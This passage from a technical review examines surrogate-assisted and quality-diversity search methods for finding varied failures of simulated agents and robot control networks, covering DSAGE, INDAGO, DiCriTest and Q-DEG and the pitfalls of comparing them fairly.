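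Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that detects runways, varying the aircraft's distance and approach angle. To estimate how often the system fails, they weighted each scenario by how likely it is in operation. But their method has no archive, so it doesn't sort failures by kind.

A smoother objective, such as the smallest distance between two cars, helps here just as it does in gradient searches.

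### Noisy rollouts

With the formulas above, the predicted mean passes exactly through every observed score. If the agent or its surroundings behave randomly, the prediction therefore includes random variation as if it were an effect of the scenario. The standard fix is to replace K with K + s²I, where s² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The mean can then pass between conflicting scores from similar scenarios.

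Noise also distorts the comparison with the elite. If f is the share of four rollouts that fail, a scenario that fails half the time will score 1 in one evaluation out of 16. It then becomes an elite that no other scenario can beat, so BOP-Elites calculates little expected improvement in its cell and may never return to it. Comparing new scenarios with the model's estimate for the elite, instead of its recorded score, would help. Kent and colleagues suggested acquisition functions designed for noise but did not test them.

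*BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) accounts for noise in a search for new materials and molecules. It draws plausible measure values from the Gaussian processes and favors candidates whose values lie far from those in the archive, after removing the estimated noise from the archive. Like novelty search and DDS, it ignores f, so it wouldn't aim for failures.

### Data and dimensions

Fitting the model exactly requires inverting the matrix K, which takes time proportional to N³, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 evaluations makes each fit a thousand times slower. Gaier and colleagues put the practical limit at a few thousand evaluations. Larger data sets require approximations, such as splitting the data into groups or summarizing it with fewer representative points. The limit matters less when a simulator is fast enough for 100,000 runs, because the tester then has less need for a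 surrogate.

The choice between the two algorithms also depends on how many machines the tester has. BOP-Elites picks one scenario at a time and waits for its result, so extra machines would not speed it up. SAIL simulated ten designs between updates to its model and could simulate more, though each choice would then rest on an older model.

A large number of parameters is harder to work around. With n parameters between 0 and 1, two random scenarios have an average squared distance of n/6. With a length scale of 0.5, the kernel value at that distance is exp(−n/3), which is 0.14 for the six parameters of the package test and 0.0002 for 25. At 25 parameters, simulating one scenario therefore gives almost no information about another chosen at random. Kent and colleagues note that Gaussian processes are generally considered unsuitable beyond about ten dimensions, but SAIL uses 16 parameters,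 so this isn't a strict limit.

Separate length scales help if only a few parameters matter. Another remedy is to confine the search for a while to a trust region, a small area around a good solution. *Trust Region-Based Bayesian Optimisation to Discover Diverse Solutions* (2025) uses trust regions to find sets of different solutions.

### Gaussian processes in recent agent tests

Recent driving tests use Gaussian processes, mostly without an archive. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) searches for scenarios in which a motion planner violates safety requirements. It found groups of failures with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid of parameter values. A full grid is a weak baseline, though, because ten values for each of six parameters require a million runs. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles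 via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes earlier work that used Gaussian process clustering to locate the boundary between crashes and safe runs.

*AutoODD* (2025) warns that in high-dimensional spaces, a Gaussian process often rates several directions as equally promising. The paper's method adds a language model that proposes new kinds of scenario, while the Gaussian process tracks coverage and targets likely failures.

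Other recent papers also look for varied failures. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) combines a surrogate's predicted probability of failure with a second objective that rewards varied inputs, and *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the agent's world as its surrogate. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) chooses a small set of varied tests using results from a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulation of a real robot. A limited literature search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that combines a Gaussian process with a quality-diversity archive to find an agent's failures, though some may exist.

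The package test would be a reasonable place to try BOP-Elites, because it has only six parameters and a Gaussian process could predict the robot's mistaken belief. A run of 1,250 evaluations would take less than two days on one machine. The main doubt is whether completion time varies smoothly enough for a Gaussian process to predict it, since the robot can switch packages abruptly.

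## Can a neural network stand in for the simulator?

Neural networks handle large numbers of evaluations and parameters better than Gaussian processes do. They also accept inputs that aren't lists of continuous numbers, such as the tile map of a game level. However, an ordinary network doesn't estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, so the search has no way to separate well-supported predictions from guesses. Researchers usually let the search follow the network's wrong predictions, then simulate the solutions it finds and retrain the network on the results.

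### The two loops

Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, introduced this approach as DSA-ME. Applied to scenarios, it works like this:

1. Simulate some random scenarios and train a network to predict f and m from them.
2. In the inner loop, start an empty archive and fill it with MAP-Elites, using only the network's predictions. This is the surrogate archive.
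3. In the outer loop, simulate the scenarios in the surrogate archive and offer them to a second archive, which stores only simulated results.
4. Add the results to the training data, retrain the network, discard the surrogate archive and return to step 2.

The second archive is the output. A wrong prediction can waste a simulator run, but it can't put a false score into that archive.

At first, the inner loop mostly finds the network's errors. Suppose 1,000 candidate layouts for the package test fall in one cell and each would really take 50 seconds. If the network's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the highest prediction will be about 66 seconds. The surrogate archive keeps that layout because the network overestimates its time the most.

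The simulator then returns 50 seconds. After retraining, the network predicts a lower value for this layout and similar ones, so the next inner loop has to find either a different prediction error or a layout that really is slow. As the errors shrink, more of the layouts in the surrogate archive are real failures. Retraining also makes the predicted measures more accurate, because each simulation shows which cell the scenario belongs in.

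Zhang and colleagues tested DSA-ME on building Hearthstone decks, not on finding failures. Each deck has 30 cards chosen from 180 candidates, and the same agent plays every deck. The objective, the measures and the number of games per evaluation are the same as in the earlier Hearthstone search with CMA-ME. The table shows averages over five trials.

| Method | Coverage | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
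| MAP-Elites | 14.4% | 90.6% |
| Network trained once, on 10,000 random decks | 21.6% | 97.1% |
| Linear model, retrained during the search | 27.9% | 96.2% |
| DSA-ME | 31.9% | 98.4% |

A linear model, which only adds up a weight for each card, filled more cells than a neural network that was never trained on its own mistakes. The training data therefore seems to matter more here than the type of model. Zhang and colleagues also froze the network from a finished DSA-ME run and used it in a new search. This did better than DSA-ME, so a fixed network can work well if its training data came from such a run. However, that data first had to be collected in the earlier run.

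Starting each inner loop with an empty archive also helped. When the game engine evaluated the decks in a surrogate archive, only 3% landed in their predicted cells, although the average deck was only 2.45 cells away. Many decks landed in the same cell as another, which left other cells empty. Nikolaidis explains that successive surrogate archives tend to fill different cells of the true archive, so together they cover it densely.

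### DSAGE in mazes and Mario levels

*Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) applied the two loops to agents in new environments. Its algorithm, DSAGE, can use any quality-diversity algorithm in the inner loop, and it changes DSA-ME in two ways.

The first change adds an intermediate prediction. One network predicts an occupancy grid, which is the number of times the agent will visit each tile. A second network predicts f and m from this grid and the environment. The simulator records the agent's path anyway, so the extra training data requires no extra runs.

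The second change is to simulate only a sample of the surrogate archive. DSAGE divides the archive into blocks of neighbouring cells and simulates one random elite from each block. Each outer loop then uses fewer evaluations, so the network can be corrected more times within the same budget.

Bhatt and colleagues tested DSAGE on two problems:

- In Maze, the search places walls on a grid of 16 by 16 tiles. The agent, trained by reinforcement learning, sees only the 5 by 5 tiles around it and has 648 steps to reach the goal. The objective is 1 if the maze has a solution and 0 otherwise, and the measures are the number of walls and the agent's average path length. One evaluation averages 50 runs. MAP-Elites runs in the inner loop, and the budget is 100,000 evaluations.
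- Mario reuses the GAN, the A* agent and the objective (how far the agent gets) from the earlier search over latent codes, but the measures are the number of sky tiles and of jumps. One evaluation averages five runs. CMA-ME runs in the inner loop, and the budget is 10,000 evaluations.

The table lists average coverage, then average QD-score, over five trials.

| Version | Maze | Mario |
|---|---|---|
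| DSAGE | 40%; 16,447 | 30%; 4,362 |
| Without the occupancy grid | 34%; 14,205 | 30%; 4,067 |
| Without sampling from the archive | 35%; 14,568 | 16%; 2,045 |
| Without either | 28%; 11,740 | 11%; 1,306 |

In Maze, plain MAP-Elites reached a QD-score of 10,481, which corresponds to 25% coverage because every stored maze scores 1. DSAGE matched that score after about 34,000 evaluations. In Mario, DSAGE reached a score of 1,306 after about 2,500 evaluations, and plain CMA-ME reached it after about 5,800. The version of DSAGE without either change needed all 10,000 evaluations to reach that score and finished significantly below CMA-ME, so adding a network can make a search worse.

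The occupancy grid helps most when the measure depends directly on it. In Maze, the path length is a multiple of the grid's sum, and predicting the grid first cut the average error from 152 steps to 97. In Mario, the grid didn't improve predictions of the number of jumps, which also depends on the order in which the agent visits the tiles. The grid doesn't record that order.

Sampling from the archive raised the number of outer loops in Maze from six or seven to about 220. This also meant more training, so Bhatt and colleagues gave the versions without sampling the same total training. In Maze, the version without either change rose only from 11,740 to 12,618, well below the 14,205 that sampling achieved. They conclude that most of the gain comes from correcting the network's errors more often. How the sample is chosen matters less. Picking elites at random, without blocks, gave 15,974 in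 Maze and made no difference in Mario.

The network's predictions remained poor throughout. In one Maze test, 0.06% of the scenarios in a surrogate archive landed in the cell the network predicted, and the average scenario landed 54 cells away. The predictions were still good enough to spread scenarios over the true archive. When DSAGE simulated one elite per block, 97% of the simulated elites landed in different cells, compared with 47% when it simulated every elite.

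Neither search maximized failure, but the Maze archive still contains mazes that have a solution (an objective of 1) but in which the agent ran out of time (a path length of 648). One such maze has very few walls, yet the agent gets stuck in the top half. The same agent had always reached the goal in three hand-made test mazes. But the solvability check uses the whole map, so it doesn't prove that an agent with the same narrow view could have found the goal in time.

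DSAGE saved simulator runs but not necessarily time. An inner loop with about 1.5 million predictions took only 90 seconds, but the Maze runs with sampling lasted about 30 hours because the network retrained so often, compared with four to five hours without sampling. A maze takes 3.5 seconds to evaluate, so there was little simulator time to save.

### Adding gradients and repair

The following year, Bhatt and colleagues applied the two loops to the package and joystick tests, where the network must predict what both a person and a robot will do. In the package test, it first predicts one occupancy grid for the person and one for the robot. They tried two versions of the inner loop. SAS uses CMA-MAE, which needs no gradients, and DSAS uses CMA-MAEGA.

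CMA-MAEGA branches along gradients as CMA-MEGA does and ranks scenarios using CMA-MAE's acceptance thresholds. Here the network supplies the gradients through backpropagation, and its predictions f̂ and m̂ replace the simulator's results. The inner loop steps along the gradients of f̂ and m̂, subtracts the repair penalty from f̂, and compares the result with the threshold of the cell that m̂ indicates.

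After the inner loop, a mixed-integer program repairs the selected package layouts, and the simulator runs them. The training data pairs the original θ with the simulation result for the repaired layout, so the network has to learn the effect of the repair as well as the simulation.

The repair penalty is essential here because the network returns a prediction for any θ, including those that place packages far outside the work area, where it has no reliable data and may predict an enormous f. Without the penalty, the search moved towards such values until numerical errors stopped it, and no SAS or DSAS run finished. Plain CMA-MAE finished without it, but with a significantly lower QD-score.

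The table gives average QD-scores after 10,000 evaluations. In the second column, the measures are the distance between packages and the highest wrong-package probability. In the third, they are the length of the robot's path and the total time that either partner waits for the other.

| Method | Joystick | Packages: distance and probability | Packages: path and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
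| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| SAS | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| DSAS | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

The joystick archive has 2,500 cells and the time limit is ten seconds, so the QD-score can't exceed 25,000. DSAS reached 86% of that. In the third column, neither network-based method differed significantly from MAP-Elites. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to how easily small random changes to the layout can vary the path length.

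In another experiment, the search could also change the simulated person's speed and rationality. CMA-MAE scored 120,687 without a network, about the same as SAS (120,790) and higher than DSAS (106,573). Bhatt and colleagues think the likely reason is that these two parameters alter the person's path much more than the package positions do, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

The network saved both time and simulator runs in the package test, where evaluations are slow. But in the joystick test, where an evaluation takes seconds, SAS and DSAS took longer than the simpler methods to reach the same QD-score.

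### What the gradients describe

Most of the improvement comes from the network, and the gradients add little. DSAS beat SAS by 2% in the joystick test and lost to it by 5% in the first version of the package test. Both differences were statistically significant. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that gradients help more in the joystick test because it has nine parameters instead of six.

Prediction errors may be another reason. Both joystick measures depend only on θ, and the network predicted them almost perfectly. But its predictions of the wrong-package probability, which ranges from 0.35 to 1 in the archive, were off by about 0.09 on average, so the gradient of that measure is probably less reliable.

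The gradients are the network's, not the simulator's. This can help where the simulator's result jumps, as in the earlier example where f goes from 0 to 10 as a package moves along a line. If the nearest simulated layouts are 1 cm from the jump on either side and the network draws a straight line between them, its slope there is 5 per centimetre, and the search can follow it to the failures. If the nearest layouts are 4 cm from the jump, the slope is 1.25 per centimetre, and the data don't show where in those 8 cm the jump lies.

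Further from the data, the slope depends mostly on how the network extrapolates. Following that slope quickly leads to inputs for which the prediction is far too high, so a search with gradients depends even more on the outer loop to correct the network. The penalty on repairs limits this problem only outside the valid region.

### The failures in the package test

In this failure, the robot set off for the same package as the person, which Bhatt and colleagues traced to how the robot picks its next package. For each package the person might be heading for, the robot finds the nearest other package it still has to stamp. It then adds up the probabilities of the destinations that lead to the same choice. In this run, the robot still had to stamp packages 1 and 2, and package 2 was closer. It headed for package 2 because the person seemed more likely to be going to package 1 or 3 than to package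 2. That sum included the probability for package 1, even though the person had already labelled it. The person was going to package 2, so the robot had to turn back to package 1.

Another delay occurred without a wrong guess, when the person and the robot both needed package 3 at the end. The person had worked on package 1 and then 2, and the robot had worked on 2 and then 1.

A mistaken robot isn't always slow, either. In one scenario the robot gave a wrong package a probability of 0.9, but this hardly affected the total time. When Bhatt and colleagues searched for fast runs instead, they found a layout that took only 31 seconds although the robot gave a wrong package a probability of 0.8. The packages were so close together that the robot could change course quickly. A developer who looked only at how accurately the robot guessed would misjudge both scenarios.

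### Learning from the agent's training logs

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has already attempted thousands of scenarios before testing begins. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents INDAGO, a tool that trains a neural network on the logs of these attempts to predict whether the agent will fail in a given scenario. INDAGO then searches for scenarios with a high predicted probability of failure and runs the agent in them.

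In one comparison, INDAGO found an average of 3 failures for a parking agent, 12 for a simulated humanoid and 10 for a self-driving car. Replaying scenarios from training found 1, 1 and 2, respectively. After more training, the agents could succeed in the scenarios they had failed. This is strong evidence that the scenarios were solvable, because the retrained agents have the same bodies and receive the same information as before.

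INDAGO looks only for likely failures, which may all be alike. *The Pursuit of Diversity* presents an extension, INDAGO-Nexus, that also maximizes how much a scenario differs from those it has already selected. It starts from scenarios that the agent failed during training and improves them with a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm. The gradient of the network's prediction guides which parameters it changes. When progress stalls, the tool saves one scenario and starts again. The agent runs only in the saved scenarios.

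To count kinds of failure, the researchers grouped the agent's recorded movements into clusters. In the parking test, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO (a median of 10 against 14.5), but they fell into more clusters (7 against 5). In the driving test, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 5.5 clusters and INDAGO found 3, though results varied widely between runs. Both tools found only one kind of failure for the humanoid.

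INDAGO-Nexus also found its first failure 18% sooner in the parking test and 67% sooner in the driving test. The second figure is less certain because some driving experiments ran on a considerably faster machine.

In the parking test, saving the scenario with the best compromise between likelihood of failure and difference from other scenarios led to 7 kinds of failure, while saving the one most likely to fail led to 3 or 4. But INDAGO-Nexus compares scenarios by their parameters, and two scenarios with different parameters can still expose the same fault. A quality-diversity archive avoids this problem if its measures describe the agent's behavior.

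### Rare failures and updated agents

Suppose an agent fails in one random scenario out of 1,000. A training set of 10,000 random scenarios then contains about ten failures, and a network that always predicts success is right 99.9% of the time. The outer loop adds more severe scenarios to the data, but only if the network's predictions already guide the search toward them to some degree. Training logs contain more failures, but many of them come from early in training, when the agent had learned little. The finished agent may handle those scenarios and fail in others.

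DSAGE's network also predicted long paths through mazes less accurately than short ones, and the longest paths are the failures a tester most needs to predict. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that this is because small changes to a maze can have large effects when paths are long. DSAGE also trains on only the most recent 20,000 evaluations, so a rare failure found early in a long search drops out of the training data, although it can remain in the archive.

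Simulating the highest predictions corrects overestimates, but it can leave underestimates in place. If the network predicts 30 seconds for a layout that takes 90, another layout will probably hold its cell in the surrogate archive, and the simulator may never run the 90-second layout. SAIL reduces this risk because its upper confidence bound favors scenarios with uncertain predictions. A tester could get a similar effect by training several networks and using the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty, but this would take more computation.

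Updating the agent causes a different problem, because the network was trained on data from the old version. It still directs the search toward failures that the developer has fixed, and it has no data on failures that the update introduced. DSAGE assumes a fixed agent, and the human-robot study kept the robot's policy fixed during each search, so neither shows how quickly a network would become accurate again after an update.

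Some of the old work would remain useful. The distance between two packages doesn't depend on the robot, so predictions of it would stay valid. The tester could also run the updated agent in every scenario from the old archive and retrain the network on the results. For the first version of the package test, which has 1,755 cells, this would take at most two and a half days on one machine, compared with two weeks for a new search of 10,000 evaluations. These runs would show which old failures remain, but finding new ones would require further search.

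## Which variants find more failures for the same budget?

No variant finds the most failures on every problem, and the ranking also depends on how one counts failures. Fifty nearly identical layouts that all make a robot fail count as fifty failing scenarios, but they may fill only one archive cell. The budget is also easy to miscount, because some methods need simulator runs that the published totals leave out.

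### The smallest possible budget

Each evaluation fills at most one new cell, so filling an archive of 10,000 cells takes at least 10,000 evaluations. If each evaluation takes four rollouts of 30 seconds, that is 333 hours, or about two weeks, of simulation on one machine. A surrogate can predict a scenario for every cell with fewer runs, but each prediction still has to be confirmed in the simulator.

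Real searches need more than this minimum because many scenarios land in cells that already have an elite. If every cell were equally likely, 10,000 evaluations would fill about 63% of the archive, and filling 99% would take about 46,000. Most searches spread their scenarios less evenly. An archive with fewer cells is therefore better for a small budget. At the same speed, the minimum for an archive of 20 by 20 cells is 13 hours.

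### What a fair comparison keeps equal

A fair comparison gives every method the same number of rollouts. Many studies fix the number of iterations instead, and the work in one iteration varies a lot between methods. In their 2021 experiments, Fontaine and Nikolaidis gave every method 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 36. Going by their descriptions of the methods, the totals come to:

| Method | Evaluations | Points at which it computes gradients |
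|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites, CMA-ME | 360,000 | 0 |
| CMA-MEGA | 370,000 | 10,000 |
| OMG-MEGA | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| Line operator plus ∇f | 720,000 | 360,000 |

CMA-MEGA had only 3% more evaluations than MAP-Elites, so extra evaluations can't explain its much higher coverage. Computing its gradients took little time on a mathematical benchmark. If a simulator doesn't provide gradients, estimating them from 100 runs at each point would add a million evaluations.

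Other methods need even more runs per solution. According to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023), ME-ES, one of the baselines in the walking-robot tests, needs 10,030 evaluations for each new solution. The version used in those tests needed only 200. Flageat and Cully propose comparing algorithms at a fixed number of samples per generation, including repeated evaluations of the same solution, instead of a fixed number of new solutions.

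The archive has to be the same too. If a search finds 5,000 elites in an archive of 100 by 100 cells, its coverage is 50%. Sorting the same elites into 200 by 200 cells would give 12.5%. Some methods also store more than one solution per cell. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) describes a variant that keeps up to 50, so it doesn't treat that variant as directly comparable with its own method.

Tuning can favor either the baseline or the new method. Fontaine and colleagues tried 101 noise levels for MAP-Elites and did not tune CMA-ME, which favored the baseline. But the 40% coverage they report for the best noise level matches their result for 20 parameters, so they probably didn't tune the noise level again for 100 parameters. In 2021, Fontaine and Nikolaidis used the same noise level for MAP-Elites with 1,000 parameters, while they tuned their new methods by hand.

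Equal numbers of rollouts can take different amounts of time. In the Hearthstone experiment, MAP-Elites could start a new evaluation whenever a processor was free, while CMA-ME and CMA-ES had to wait for a whole generation to finish. The wait is longer when some runs are much slower than others, as in tests where a failing robot uses up the full time limit. Training a surrogate also adds time.

### Does CMA-ME lose its lead with more parameters?

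CMA-ME beat MAP-Elites on the 100-parameter sphere benchmark in 2019, but it did far worse than MAP-Elites with the line operator on the 1,000-parameter version in 2021. The two tests also differed in other ways. The table compares the coverage figures, with the 2019 CMA-ME results using improvement emitters. The study that introduced CMA-MAE is the source of the 2023 figures, and it switched off one of CMA-ME's restart rules.

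| Problem | MAP-Elites | With the line operator | CMA-ME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, 100 parameters (2019) | 15.6% | not run | 20.9% |
| Sphere, 100 parameters (2023) | 50.8% | 60.4% | 42.8% |
| Sphere, 1,000 parameters (2021) | 1.2% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| Arm, 1,000 joints (2021) | 8.1% | 35.8% | 57.0% |

With 1,000 parameters, CMA-ME performs about as well as plain MAP-Elites, and both fill little of the archive beyond its middle. Only the line operator does better, and the 2019 study did not include it. The line operator also beat CMA-ME with 100 parameters in 2023, so the reversal comes partly from a stronger baseline.

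The rest probably comes from the steps being small compared with the cells. With 1,000 parameters, noise of size 0.5 in each typically moves a measure by about 11, while a cell is about 51 wide. At CMA-ME's initial step size, most of a generation therefore lands in the same few cells, so the ranking gives little information about which direction leads outwards.

The line operator doesn't have this problem. It moves a scenario by a fraction of the difference between two elites, and on this benchmark the measures move by the same fraction, as long as the parameters stay within their limits. If two elites are ten cells apart, a typical move is two cells, whether there are 100 parameters or 1,000. The move can also lead away from the other elite, which extends the explored area. This argument doesn't apply to the arm, whose measures aren't linear in its joint angles, and CMA-ME is well ahead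 there.

A ranking from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on another. Even within the package test, CMA-MAE beat MAP-Elites with one pair of measures and lost to it with the other.

### Who runs the benchmarks

Many of these comparisons come from the designers of the winning method. Stefanos Nikolaidis co-authored the papers that introduced CMA-ME, CMA-MEGA, CMA-MAE and DMS, and he and several of his co-authors wrote the pyribs library. Shared code makes the comparisons more consistent but not independent. Cully's mixed results for CMA-ME come from a different group.

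Another library, QDax, runs simulations on graphics processors. According to Flageat and Cully, such tools allow 10 or 100 times as many evaluations per generation in the same time, and earlier tests showed that MAP-Elites still works well with such large generations. Their benchmark covers versions of MAP-Elites for noisy problems and excludes gradient methods, partly because of the evaluations some of them need. There seems to be no independent benchmark that runs emitters, gradient methods and surrogates on the same agent with the same number of rollouts.

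### Counting failures directly

*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) counted failures on five agents: one that steers aircraft away from collisions, a team that has to reach its targets without colliding, a two-legged walking robot, and two that drive cars in CARLA. A scenario counts as a failure if the agent fails its task or exceeds the permitted number of attempts.

DiCriTest divides the parameter space into boxes and records how many tests each box has had and what share of them failed. It does not keep an archive of elites. As long as it keeps finding failures, it makes small changes to stored scenarios whose results are sensitive to such changes. When the recent failure rate drops below a threshold, it moves to untested boxes. It usually picks untested boxes next to those with a high share of failures, but 20% of the time it picks from all untested boxes.

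DiCriTest found 172% more failures than random sampling for the aircraft, 114% more for the team and 37% more for the walking robot. Chu and colleagues did not run random sampling on the driving agents, because CARLA takes its scenarios from a predefined library. They also compared DiCriTest with MDPFuzz, a general testing tool that repeatedly changes earlier scenarios. DiCriTest found 56% more failures on average, but much of this came from one driving agent, where the gain was 183%. On the other four, the gain was between 20% and 31%.

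More failures didn't always mean more variety. Random sampling reached more boxes than DiCriTest for the aircraft (303 against 135) and the team (783 against 645). DiCriTest reached more only for the walking robot (151 against 110).

The comparison with random sampling may also leave out some of DiCriTest's runs. According to the pseudocode, DiCriTest runs the agent in every scenario of a starting database before it begins to count tests. This adds only 2% to the budget for the aircraft, but it doubles the budget for the walking robot from 1,000 runs to 2,000. Random sampling found 73% as many failures as DiCriTest on the robot. If it didn't get the extra 1,000 runs, adding them would raise that figure to about 146%.

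The aircraft results also show how much tuning matters. Chu and colleagues tried six settings for how often DiCriTest picks boxes near known failures. DiCriTest found between 585 and 973 failures depending on the setting, and the main comparison uses the best one. MDPFuzz found about 800, more than DiCriTest found with four of the six settings.

### How luck inflates an archive

The walking-robot tests showed that an archive keeps lucky scores when the agent or its surroundings behave randomly. Suppose an agent fails in a scenario 30% of the time. The probability that exactly three of four rollouts fail is

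4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 ≈ 7.6%.

If a search tries 50 such scenarios in one cell, the probability that at least one scores 0.75 is 1 − (1 − 0.076)⁵⁰, or about 98%. The archive then shows a failure rate of 75% where the true rate is 30%.

The inflation grows with the number of attempts. If four failures out of four count as zero, as in the search by Zhao and colleagues, the expected score of the elite is 0.29 after one candidate, 0.63 after ten and 0.75 after 50. A method that sends more candidates to each cell therefore gets a higher QD-score, even if its scenarios are no worse for the agent. One unusual run may also change a scenario's measures enough to place it in an empty cell that it would rarely reach again, which inflates coverage.

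*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* distinguishes the "illusory" archive that a search returns from a corrected one. To build the corrected archive, Flageat and Cully evaluate each elite 512 more times, take the median score and measures, and sort the elites into cells again. For pass-or-fail results, the average is a better choice than the median, which is nearly always 0 or 1.

Flageat and Cully don't count these extra evaluations towards a method's budget, but they are far too many for a slow simulator. With 1,000 elites and 30-second rollouts, 512 repetitions would take 178 days on one machine. Ten repetitions would take three and a half days and still expose most lucky elites. A scenario with a true failure rate of 30% fails in at least eight of ten new rollouts only 0.16% of the time. The tester has to leave out the original four rollouts, because the scenario was selected for its results in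 them.

### Correcting for luck during the search

Checking the elites at the end exposes false ones, but it can't bring back the scenarios they displaced. If a scenario with a true failure rate of 60% happened to score 0.5, it would have lost its cell to the lucky one that scored 0.75.

The simplest way to prevent this is to run each candidate more times. With 16 rollouts, a scenario with a true failure rate of 30% scores 0.75 or more about once in 3,800 attempts, so 50 such candidates would produce an elite with that inflated score only about 1% of the time. But the same budget then tests only a quarter as many scenarios.

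Adaptive sampling concentrates rollouts on elites and the scenarios that might replace them. A new scenario needs as many evaluations as the elite it challenges, but the search drops it early if it does badly. Each challenge also adds one evaluation of the elite. After 12 more rollouts, the lucky elite in the example would average about 0.41. If new results place an elite in another cell, it moves there and a reserve takes its place. According to *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, adaptive sampling takes fewer evaluations than repeatedly testing every candidate but still converges more slowly than ordinary MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully add that each step depends on the result of the one before, so running simulations in parallel hardly helps.

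Archive-sampling is a parallel alternative that re-evaluates every elite once per generation. It suits simulators that run thousands of copies at once. With 1,000 filled cells and 36 new candidates per generation, about 97% of the runs would re-evaluate existing elites.

Deep-Grid avoids repeated evaluations by keeping several solutions in each cell. It always admits a new solution, even if it replaces a better one, and it chooses parents with probability proportional to their score. A lucky solution soon disappears, while one that reliably scores well tends to leave similar descendants in the cell. However, Deep-Grid struggles to converge on the best solutions. In a failure search it could also discard a severe failure, so the tester should keep a separate record of every failure found.

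Some of these methods also favor solutions whose results vary little, which is useful for robot gaits. In a failure search, this preference would push out scenarios in which the agent fails about half the time, because a pass-or-fail result varies least when the agent always passes or always fails.

### Q-DEG on robots that follow instructions

Zhao and colleagues published a search called Q-DEG in October 2026. Its 25 parameters control the objects, the camera, the light, and the colors of the background and the reflections. Q-DEG runs four rollouts in each environment.

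Q-DEG takes its measures from the neural network that controls the robot. At the start of each rollout, it records the network's activations, the 1,024 to 4,096 internal values that the network uses to compute the robot's movements. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces these values to two numbers that retain about half of the variation. The two numbers form the axes of an archive with 100 by 100 cells.

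This way, the tester doesn't have to design any measures, but she needs access to the network's internals, and the axes have no plain meaning. The activations also reflect the network's response to a scene before the robot moves, so a single fault could fill many cells.

Zhao and colleagues tested three control networks (π₀-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅) on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. They compared Q-DEG with random sampling near the normal environment and with CMA-ES, which maximized only the failure rate. Each method had 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 environments, so Q-DEG could fill at most 8% of an archive. Instead of measuring how much of the archive was filled, they counted the environments in which some but not all rollouts failed. They measured variety by using a separate image network to calculate how much the starting images differed.

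Q-DEG found the most varied environments for all three networks. CMA-ES generally found about as many, but they clustered around a few arrangements, and Q-DEG found more for π₀.₅, the hardest network to defeat. Sampling parameters uniformly over their whole range worked badly because the weaker networks then failed every rollout in most environments. Uniform sampling found no environments that counted for π₀-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π₀.₅. Neither main baseline keeps an archive, so these results support searching for variety but don't show whether Q-DEG would beat MAP-Elites or CMA-ME.

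Part of the count is due to chance. In the normal environment, the three networks failed 3.2%, 3.8% and 1.6% of the time. If failures were equally likely in every task, 800 copies of that unchanged environment would add about 98, 115 and 50 to the networks' respective counts.

Zhao and colleagues tested which failures recurred by setting aside a fifth of each method's environments and running the original networks in them four more times. The table shows how often the networks failed in these reruns.

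| Network | Random sampling | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 71% | 72% | 45% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 44% | 54% | 53% |
| π₀.₅ | 23% | 45% | 62% |

During the search, the policy failed at least 25% of its rollouts in each of these environments. For π₀.₅ in the environments found by random sampling, the new failure rate of 23% is below that minimum, as one would expect if luck had inflated the scores. Q-DEG's environments were the most severe for π₀.₅ but the least severe for π₀-FAST.

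Q-DEG's scoring rule doesn't favor the scenarios that fail most often. A scenario scores zero if all four rollouts fail, so one with a true failure rate p has an average score of p − p⁴, which is highest when p is 63%. A scenario that fails 90% of the time scores 0.24 on average, compared with 0.29 for one that fails 30% of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose the rule because they also wanted successful rollouts to train on.

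They then trained each network on its own successes in the environments that each method had found, plus a little of the original training data. The table shows the success rate averaged over the three sets of difficult environments, then the success rate in the normal environment.

| Network | Before training | Random sampling | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 37%; 97% | 43%; 69% | 33%; 83% | 45%; 90% |
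| OpenVLA-OFT | 50%; 96% | 62%; 95% | 58%; 87% | 74%; 94% |
| π₀.₅ | 57%; 98% | 63%; 86% | 74%; 94% | 76%; 96% |

Q-DEG had the highest average success in difficult environments for every network, but its lead was large only for OpenVLA-OFT. For π₀.₅, CMA-ES came close, and each method did better on the environments it had found itself. All the training reduced success in the normal environment, though training with Q-DEG usually reduced it least.

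Zhao and colleagues also tested the trained networks on a real robot arm, using a version of π₀.₅. The two tasks were to pick out a bowl at the center of the table and one next to a plate. Each method that trained on simulated rollouts had 832 of them, and the baseline without rollouts got the same amount of extra training on its original demonstrations. A trial succeeded if the gripper reached the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The network trained with Q-DEG reached the correct bowl more consistently, while the others often moved to the same wrong places.

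The experiment tests whether training on Q-DEG's environments helps a real robot arm. With 20 trials per network and task, two success rates near 50% must differ by about 30 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Zhao and colleagues did not rebuild the simulated environments around the arm, so it is unknown how many of the simulated failures would occur in reality.
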